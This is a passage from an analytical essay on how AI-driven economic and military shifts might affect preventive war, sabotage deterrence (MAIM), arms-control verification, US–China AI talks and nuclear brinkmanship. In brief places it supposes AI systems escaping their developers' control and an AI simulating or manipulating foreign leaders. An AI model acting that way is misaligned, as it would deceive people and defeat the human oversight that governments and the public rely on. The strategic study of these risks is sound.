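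There is little sign yet of the self-reinforcing progress that drives RAND's extreme results. If each generation of AI were making the next one arrive faster, the index should curve upwards. Epoch AI finds that it has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. That is faster than the six points a year for models without such reasoning, but it looks like a one-time increase in speed. This evidence is not conclusive, because points may be harder to gain at higher levels, in which case a straight line could still mean some acceleration. AI may also already be doing useful research whose effects haven't shown up, and steady past progress can't rule out a sudden change once AI can do all of the research.

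### From output to military power

A larger economy doesn't automatically give a country stronger armed forces. The United States had the world's largest economy in 1914, but its army had fewer than 100,000 soldiers. Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage is different from the power to coerce others, and leaves open whether such an advantage would lead to military dominance.

A government that decides to convert its wealth into weapons still needs time to do it. American factories took four years, from 1940 to 1944, to raise annual production of military aircraft from about 6,000 to 96,000. Modern weapons are more complicated. The United States signed the main development contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

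In a fast-growing economy, such delays leave a country's forces far behind its output. In the earlier two-country example, the leader produces 51 times as much as the follower in year 49. If weapons take five years to arrive, those delivered in year 49 were funded in year 44, when the leader produced only about nine times as much. AI might shorten the delay, but building and testing the weapons would still take time.

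A poorer state can also spend a larger share of its output on its armed forces. SIPRI estimates that Russia spent about 7 per cent in 2024 and the United States about 3.4 per cent. American spending was less than seven times Russia's, although the American economy is about 15 times larger. But a larger share can't make up for a big enough gap in output. If a country's economy were 100 times the size of its rival's, and the rival spent a fifth of its output on weapons, the country could match that spending with 0.2 per cent of its own output.

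### Could a much poorer state still deter?

Russia shows that a nuclear power can deter a far richer one, as Winter-Levy argues. A country doesn't need to be rich to maintain a large nuclear arsenal. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that Russia spent about $8 billion on its nuclear forces in 2024, or roughly 0.4 per cent of its output.

Poverty can still weaken a deterrent. Russian output fell by about 40 per cent in the 1990s, and Russian missile submarines made no deterrent patrols in 2002, according to US naval intelligence. Russia kept thousands of warheads, but more of them were in places where an attacker could find them. This decline led Lieber and Press to argue that an American first strike might succeed.

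Growth would also let the leader pay for defences that are too expensive now. Suppose a rival spends 0.4 per cent of its output on extra missiles, and stopping each one costs 1,000 times as much as building it, which is roughly the American Physical Society panel's estimate for interceptors in orbit. A leader with an economy 15 times the size of the rival's would have to spend about 27 per cent of its output to keep up. With an economy 100 times the size, it would have to spend only 4 per cent, even if interceptors got no cheaper.

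Today's Russia is therefore weak evidence about a world with a 100-fold gap. The leader would still need better technology as well as a bigger budget to find hidden submarines and tell warheads from good decoys. It would probably have better technology by then, since the same AI would be driving its growth. Moving industry into space might also protect its economy from retaliation, but most of its people would presumably still live on Earth.

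Even if a poor nuclear state kept a secure deterrent, it could protect only what it would credibly risk nuclear war over. Russia's arsenal can deter an invasion of Russia, but it couldn't stop a country with most of the world's output from buying the loyalty of Russia's trading partners, setting the terms on which everyone else got advanced technology, or taking most of the resources in space.

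## Bargaining models of preventive war and sabotage

A government that expects to fall far behind a rival may start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Political scientists explain such wars with bargaining models, which start from the question of why states fight when they could divide whatever they are fighting over.

### Promises a rising state can't make

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon pointed out that war destroys things both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory, and a war would destroy 30 per cent of its value. Each has an even chance of winning what remains, so fighting is worth 35 per cent of the territory's original value to each. Both sides would do better than war under any split that gives each more than 35 per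 cent.

Fearon looked for reasons rational leaders might still fail to agree. They may know things about their own strength that the other side doesn't, and have reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, which arises when one side will later have the power and incentive to break a deal, and nobody can force it to keep its word. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength.

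Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war work this way. They all involve a large, rapid shift in power.

### A worked example

Suppose the disputed territory produces 1 unit of value a year forever, and both states weight each year's value at *δ* times the previous year's. If *δ* is 0.9, owning the whole territory forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*₁, which falls to *p*₂ from next year. The winner takes the whole territory, but war permanently destroys a share *d* of its value.

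Attacking now is therefore worth *p*₁(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*) to the declining state. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole territory, worth 1. From next year the rising state needs to offer only as much as the declining state could expect from a war at that point. The declining state therefore attacks if

*p*₁(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*) > 1 + *δp*₂(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*).

The table uses *p*₁ = 0.5, *p*₂ = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.9.

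| Share destroyed by war (*d*) | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can be worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 1.63 | Attack |
| 70% | 1.5 | 1.27 | Attack |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.09 | Wait |

The two states fight unless war would destroy at least about 76 per cent of the value, although a peaceful deal could leave both better off. If war would destroy 30 per cent, for example, fighting is worth 3.5 to each state. The rising state could instead offer the declining state 40 per cent of the territory for ever, which would be worth 4 to the declining state and 6 to the rising one. But next year the rising state could cut that share to 7 per cent, and the declining state would have to accept because fighting would no longer get it more.

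The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by 0.1 a year, from 0.5 to 0.1 over four years, the two states could avoid war even if it would destroy only 30 per cent of the territory's value. But the rising state would have to give up 98 per cent of the territory's value in the first year and still 77 per cent in the fourth. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in less than a decade would therefore make bargaining harder, because the leader would have little time to make the concessions needed to keep its rivals from attacking.

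Very destructive weapons prevent war in this model, but the declining state can still lose nearly all its territory in peace. At 90 per cent destruction, the rising state can leave it with 1 per cent of the territory from next year onwards, but has to offer it at least 41 per cent this year to keep it from attacking.

The model understates the damage from nuclear war because it counts only the loss of part of the prize. In the earlier inequality for an attacker, losses from retaliation could be 20 or 100 times what the attacker hoped to gain. Facing such losses, a declining nuclear power would be unlikely to start an all-out war over a shift in power and would look for a less destructive way to stop the shift.

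### When nobody is sure a shift is coming

In Powell's simplest cases, both sides can foresee the shift in power. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), treat the shift as something a state chooses by investing in weapons. If its rival could see the investment and credibly threaten to attack, the state would not invest, and there would be neither a shift nor a war. War becomes a danger when the rival has poor information, because a state may gamble that a secret programme will go unnoticed, and the rival may attack a state that has no such programme. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the United States feared a weapons programme that Iraq had abandoned.

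A rival has to judge how far an AI project has got and whether its success would bring military dominance. Spies might find out the first, but even the project's own engineers may not know the second. American intelligence was badly wrong about a much simpler question, when the first Soviet atomic bomb would be ready.

Uncertainty changes the case for sabotage as well as the case for war. Let *r* be the chance that a rival's project really would lead to domination, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it in that case, and *e* the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war. If keeping the present balance is worth 1, being dominated is worth 0 and nuclear war is worth −*L*, sabotage is better than doing nothing when

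*rs* > *e*(*L* + 1 − *r*).

If *L* = 20 and sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of working, a saboteur that is 90 per cent sure the threat is real can accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 1.3 per cent. The limit falls to 0.7 per cent if it is 50 per cent sure, and to 0.14 per cent if it is 10 per cent sure. Covert hacking might carry a risk that low, but few leaders could believe the same of a missile strike on another nuclear power's territory.

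### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that relies on the threat of such sabotage. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence puts its rivals' survival at risk, because it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect a rival to disable the project, and a state that foresees this has little reason to race. In the terms used earlier, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the bid fail.

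Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe measures. A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly interfere with training so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supplies with cyberweapons, and then with missiles or bombs. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because hacking and espionage are fairly easy. They also claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, whether or not those powers have recognised it.

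States have to maintain the regime to keep it stable. Each side has to know that the other is willing to sabotage its AI projects, and roughly what would provoke each step of escalation, so that it doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments should build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They should also agree not to fortify their AI projects. The model for this is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

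States also need a way to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They hope the standoff will give states time to set up inspections, and perhaps off-switches that several states control jointly. They don't intend it to last for decades.

### Would the threat work?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects the main objections and the answers to them. Delaney assumes that the United States leads and that China might sabotage it, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to sabotage, since it can't otherwise compete in AI.

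The nuclear comparison is weakest on red lines. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project becomes more capable in small steps. The usual proposed red line is the point at which AI starts to improve itself, and Delaney thinks even that is fuzzy. The leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seems worth a crisis. One answer is that vague threats can still deter. Nobody has announced exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot. A saboteur could also reveal its limits by starting with small attacks and pausing to negotiate.

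These answers are reasonable if the shift takes years, but if it takes months, a series of small attacks and talks could use up all the time available. In Sytsma's simulations, denial worked better when it began early, which also suggests that a worried rival shouldn't wait for clear proof. The rival would then have to act when it knew least about whether the threat was real.

A leader might also hide its project in underground data centres or spread it out by training one model across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could sabotage it during construction, and insiders could still leak or tamper with the work. This reply is stronger for underground centres than for distributed training, because the leader might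 already own many ordinary sites.

Even a successful attack may not delay a project for long. Iran needed only months to replace the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor forced Iraq to use slower methods but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. A state whose data centres have been bombed still has its researchers and probably copies of its models.

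But sabotaging AI projects could matter even if it caused only a short delay. If China kept working, a six-month delay would remove most of the American lead of about seven months, so the United States would probably see the attack as an attempt to win the race. Delaney expects the United States to be much more likely to retaliate if China sabotages American projects while expanding its own. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself.

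The leader may also be better at cyber defence, since the AI models that have quickly improved at attacking test networks can also search the leader's own software for flaws. If hacking stopped working, the saboteur would have to give up or move to physical attacks, which carry a much higher risk of war. The main weakness of MAIM is therefore that sabotage forceful enough to stop the leader may start the war that the regime is supposed to prevent.

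### Delaney's three premises

Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and gives a probability for each. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China expects that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 25 per cent that all three claims hold.

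The same numbers also imply how likely the other outcomes are.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but causes no long delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes a long delay and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes a long delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

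For every three cases in which MAIM worked, there would be two in which China badly damaged American AI but the United States refused to yield. Those confrontations would be extremely dangerous, though not all would end in war. The probabilities are one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them greatly affect the results. Raising each to 80 per cent would double the chance that MAIM works, to 51 per cent.

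Delaney treats whether MAIM is desirable as a separate question from this forecast. People who think superintelligence is very likely to escape control may accept some risk of war to gain more time, while people more worried about nuclear war or Chinese influence over the future may not. These two groups would favor conflicting policies. Supporters of MAIM might deliberately leave AI companies below the highest level of cybersecurity so that China could see their work and interfere without using missiles. But criminals and terrorists could use the same openings to steal dangerous models, which Hendrycks and colleagues also want to prevent.

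### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Rivals wouldn't need to sabotage the leader if it could convince them that it wouldn't use its advantage against them. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive strategic advantage, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem.

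One of Delaney's suggestions is to build the promise into the AI. The United States could train its systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that restriction. China would have to verify that the training had worked and that no other version existed. The American government would also have to accept an AI that could disobey it, which he doubts it would do.

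He also notes that a country able to dominate China might still decide it isn't worth doing. A confrontation might divert resources from rapid growth at home, interrupt profitable trade and leave some risk to American cities. These drawbacks might restrain the leading country for a time, but they would give China little security because they could shrink as the lead grew.

### The Manhattan Trap

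Some American advocates of racing to build superintelligence propose a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these advocates' reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept two of the advocates' premises: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care most about survival.

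On those premises, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of such a war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but Katzke and Futerman assume they do. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rivals might believe they could win the race themselves, in which case the United States could not count on winning.

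Two more dangers follow from the same premises. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its own country if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. If the government kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman don't put numbers on these risks, but if a state had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three, it would have only about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

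They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does best by racing whatever the other does. The payoffs in this table are invented to show the structure.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
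| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will too. If being left behind is worth −5 instead of 0, it needs to be about 86 per cent sure. If winning alone is worth 4 instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a state does better by not holding back even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

Some American officials seem to think that being left behind would be very bad. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A government that believes this will demand very strong evidence before it holds back.

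*The Manhattan Trap* is a good answer to anyone who believes both that superintelligence would bring total dominance and that China would do nothing about it. It shows that racing is dangerous if the first belief is true, but not that holding back is safe. A leader might still race if it doubted that its rival was holding back, or if it thought that it could control the AI and its rival couldn't. Katzke and Futerman therefore hope that states can verify each other's restraint.

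### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of advanced AI to count. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and large data centres need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors could compare factory records with the chips they found in each data centre.

They could also check what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots matched that record. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of the declared chips and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one chip used in the run. This method would not find undeclared chips, so it works only if the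 count of chips is nearly complete.

Better training methods would be harder to police than chips. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow stronger AI every year. A finished model would also be hard to police because it fits on a few storage drives.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and because the project would be separate from the ordinary economy. Those conditions would hold for a secret government compound in the desert, but much less so for companies that sell their best models to the public and train the next ones on the same kinds of chip. Military and civilian versions of advanced AI increasingly look alike, and the technology is increasingly widespread in the economy. Jane Vaynman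 and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology has both of these features.

### Why a leader might refuse

The leader has more to lose from a limit than its rivals do, because it would give up its existing advantage in return for a promise that they might break once they had caught up. The commitment problem therefore affects both sides of a deal.

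Inspections can also weaken the state that accepts them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that agreements often fail because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also show the other side where to attack. An inspector in an AI data centre might learn how to copy the model or sabotage the building. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that examine the code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspector's software, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

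Powell's model suggests that states could aim to slow the most dangerous work rather than ban it permanently. If they agreed to do so, the balance of power would shift gradually, giving the leader more time to offer concessions and inspectors more time to detect cheating before it mattered. But a slowdown helps only if it applies to all the leading states and the leader keeps offering generous terms throughout.

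### The US–China talks in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have announced no limits on its capabilities. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

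The most practical result so far is a plan for a direct channel through which the US and Chinese governments would alert each other to serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. The channel could help the victim of a runaway AI agent tell an accident from an attack. It would help less with deliberate sabotage, since a state that had secretly attacked a data centre would have no reason to report it.

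Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Safety tests are fairly easy to share because they can make both countries safer without revealing how either builds its models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how to monitor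 compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, because an army could keep a person in the loop during an inspection and then remove that step with a software update. The agreement also wouldn't stop either side from using AI to design better weapons or to plan a disarming strike that a person then ordered.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

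The United States is trying to preserve its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restrictions may keep powerful AI away from the Chinese armed forces, but they also give China a reason to expect power to shift against it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thought made cooperation harder. That belief may also make preventive action less likely, because a state that expects to catch up has less reason to attack.

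American officials have tried to reassure China directly. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States was not seeking to strangle China or change its regime, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said the United States would insist on a favourable balance of power in the region. In November the two countries' armed forces held talks on crisis communication and avoiding accidents at sea, and Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time that year within days of Colby's speech.

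Reassurances like Colby's may describe American intentions accurately, but they can't bind a later government with a much larger lead. Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

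## Brinkmanship theory and simulated crises

A state with a large lead in AI may never be sure enough of success to try to disarm its rivals, but it could still try to coerce them by deliberately raising the risk of a nuclear war that would ruin both sides. Strategists call this brinkmanship. A weaker state can also use it, and may be willing to take more risk.

### Threats that leave something to chance

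A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state can instead start a blockade or a small war that might escalate out of control, and refuse to stop until the other side gives way. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one of them can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both.

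The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 involved this kind of risk. The press feature *How AI could make wars go nuclear* recounts how a Soviet submarine captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo after American depth charges hit his boat and he couldn't reach Moscow. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted him to fire it.

How much risk a state should run depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose a state that stands firm either ends up in a nuclear war and loses *L*, or sees its opponent back down and gains *V*. If it would neither gain nor lose by backing down itself, it should stand firm only while the chance of war is below *V*/(*V* + *L*). When *L* is 50 times *V*, the limit is about 2 per cent. An opponent that would lose as much in a war but values winning five times as highly can tolerate about 9 per cent, so it should win the contest.

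AI could change this result without making a disarming strike possible. If better sensors and missile defences cut the leader's expected loss from 50*V* to 10*V*, the leader could also tolerate a risk of about 9 per cent. Starting a nuclear war would still be foolish, but the leader could push much harder in a crisis.

Scholars dispute whether nuclear superiority has worked this way in the past. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, Matthew Kroenig argues that superiority makes states more willing to take risks and so improves their bargaining position, while Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful beyond self-defence. Nuclear threats have often seemed hollow even against states that could not retaliate, because using the bomb would have done the attacker so much political damage. In 1999, a year after its nuclear tests, Pakistan sent troops into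 Indian-controlled Kashmir, but it withdrew after India fought back.

### When states can fight as well as threaten

Schelling called brinkmanship a contest of nerve, but nuclear powers can also fight limited wars, in which military strength matters. Robert Powell's "Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power" (2015) models brinkmanship and limited war together. In the model, a state chooses how much force to use. Using more raises its chance of winning the limited war but also the risk of nuclear war, so it may hold some back.

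The invented numbers below illustrate this trade-off. Winning is worth 1, losing the limited war is worth 0 and nuclear war is worth −20.

| Attacker's choice | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of winning if the war stays limited | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small force | 0.5% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Large force | 3% | 90% | 0.27 |
| Small force with much better AI | 0.5% | 80% | 0.70 |
| The same, after the rival makes escalation more likely | 4% | 80% | −0.03 |

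Better AI lets the attacker win more often without using a larger force. But the rival can cancel the whole advantage by raising the chance of nuclear war to 4 per cent, such as by moving short-range nuclear weapons close to the front. Powell's model helps explain why states with weaker conventional forces choose such postures. For example, to deter a conventional attack by India, Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

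A quick conventional victory might therefore be especially dangerous. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment said in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that if AI let the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would face pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

### The fear of being struck first

Schelling described a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling called the equivalent problem between states the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

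Suppose a state would lose *F* if it attacked first and *S* if its enemy did, and it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *q*. If it has no other options, it should attack when *q* is greater than *F*/*S*. With secure forces on both sides, *F* might be 95 and *S* 100, so a state would have to be 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming. If AI cut the leading state's losses from striking first to 20, that state would need to be only 20 per cent sure. Its rival would know this and have more reason to expect an attack, so it might prepare to strike first. The leading state might see those preparations and become more fearful.

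In ordinary times *q* is close to zero, so neither state has reason to attack. States also usually have other options, such as sending more submarines to sea. The danger comes in a crisis, when *q* is already high and a precaution can look like preparation for an attack.

Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, warned in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959) that two nuclear-armed states don't automatically deter each other. He wrote that a retaliatory force must operate reliably in peacetime at an affordable cost, survive an attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the enemy's defences, and destroy its targets despite civil defences such as shelters.

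Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and loses 10 per cent of those remaining at each of the six steps. About 530 would succeed. If a rival's AI raised the losses to 50 per cent at three of the steps, about 90 would succeed. That would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, but the state's leaders would have good reason to worry about further progress.

Wohlstetter also argued that attacking could sometimes look like the smaller risk. He thought Soviet leaders might see it that way if they faced a disastrous defeat in a local war, a spreading revolt among their satellite states, or an expected American attack. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless might reason the same way.

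### How threatened states might change their forces

States can respond to a threat to their nuclear forces in several ways, most of which create new dangers.

| Response | Problem it addresses | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | Accurate attacks and missile defence | An arms race |
| Submarines at sea and launchers on the road | Surprise attack | Dispersal may look like preparation for war |
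| Launch on warning | Destruction of silos | A false alarm starts a war |
| Letting commanders decide when to fire | Loss of leaders or communications | Unauthorised use |
| Automated launch | Loss of leaders, or too little time to decide | A fault or deception starts a war |

Some of this is already happening, though not necessarily because of AI. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a projection that China's arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. It also mentions that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version of Perimetr, Russia's semi-automatic launch system. A 2022 North Korean law requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command.

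Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). A government might abandon such a promise if it feared that its deterrent was at risk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries should be less likely to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability.

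A state can change its forces without proof that a rival's AI works. Suppose launch on warning would prevent any disarming attack but add a 0.5 per cent chance each year of accidental nuclear war. A government that puts the yearly chance of a disarming attack at 0.1 per cent should reject launch on warning, while one that puts the chance at 2 per cent should adopt it, even if its fears are groundless. Whether or not those fears are justified, the policy would add a nearly 10 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war over 20 years.

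Governments also have to act on forecasts, because new forces take so long to build: most of a decade, in some cases, for a missile submarine. A state that waited to see whether its rival's underwater drones could find submarines might not have time to respond.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a mistaken belief can lead a state to expand its nuclear forces and take more risks with them. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American officials feared it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The United States put about a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert, began keeping some in the air with nuclear weapons on board, and sped up its own missile programmes. The gap turned out not to exist, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Bombers on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering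 plutonium both times.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed. Its warnings contributed to the 1983 war scare, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. Modern AI could analyse much more evidence, but officials could still bias it by choosing which evidence to give it.

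### Demands too small to justify nuclear war

A leading state might try to dominate a nuclear-armed rival without ever giving it a good enough reason to fight. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how the leading state could build overwhelming conventional forces and then demand one concession at a time. Meanwhile, it could make deniable attacks on the rival's industry and research, and use propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. The essay's example is an American campaign for Taiwan's independence.

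According to the essay, nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to develop its own AI and better-protected forces. A state that can't use the time this way will eventually lose its power, so the essay's conclusions differ from one nuclear state to another.

| Target of American pressure | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | Its deterrent would probably hold | It has its own AI industry and can respond |
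| Russia | It could gradually become obsolete and perhaps collapse | It has a large arsenal but can barely compete in AI |
| Smaller nuclear states | They are much easier to disarm or dominate | They have fewer warheads and depend more on others |

The verdict on China is plausible while Chinese AI is only months behind, though a much larger gap would weaken it. The verdict on Russia relies on the precedent of the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat after a long and costly arms race. That precedent doesn't show that a nuclear deterrent stops working over time, because the Soviet collapse also had causes unrelated to the arms race, and Russia inherited an arsenal that still deters. The essay also accepts that China might supply Russia with chips and advanced AI.

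North Korea contradicts the conclusion about smaller states. The essay cites North Korea's dependence on Chinese food and coal as a source of leverage, and China accounts for most of the country's trade. But China could not stop it from building and testing nuclear weapons. A poor state can refuse a much richer state's demands if it is willing to suffer and the richer state fears what would follow the poor state's collapse.

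The most serious objection, which the essay itself raises, is that nobody can predict which demand would lead to nuclear war. Leaders may react to a threat to their government or an insult to their honour, and they may not know their own limits in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a report that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 without using nuclear weapons, but its army retreated in fairly good order, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right.

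A leader can't safely assume that a rival that has given in many times will give in again. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival would never use nuclear weapons, and a 50% chance that it would use them in response to one of 20 successive demands, with each demand equally likely to trigger their use.

| Demands accepted so far | Chance that the rival would never use nuclear weapons | Chance that the next demand leads to nuclear war |
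|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 67% | 3.3% |
| 19 | 95% | 4.8% |

The leader becomes more confident that its rival is bluffing, yet the risk from the next demand nearly doubles. Under other assumptions, the risk could fall over time, but the leader wouldn't know which assumptions were right.

The essay suggests that an AI able to simulate or manipulate foreign leaders might overcome this problem. According to the essay, such persuasion would probably work well on people without help, but leaders with their own AI advisers could resist it. In a reply to a reader, the author also warned that a government whose automated industry no longer needed its citizens might care less about protecting them and become more willing to take nuclear risks.

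### An experiment with automated nuclear threats

Handing the decision to launch to a machine could make a nuclear threat more believable, because the machine would carry out even a suicidal order. This is usually compared to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver without a wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must do so to avoid a crash.

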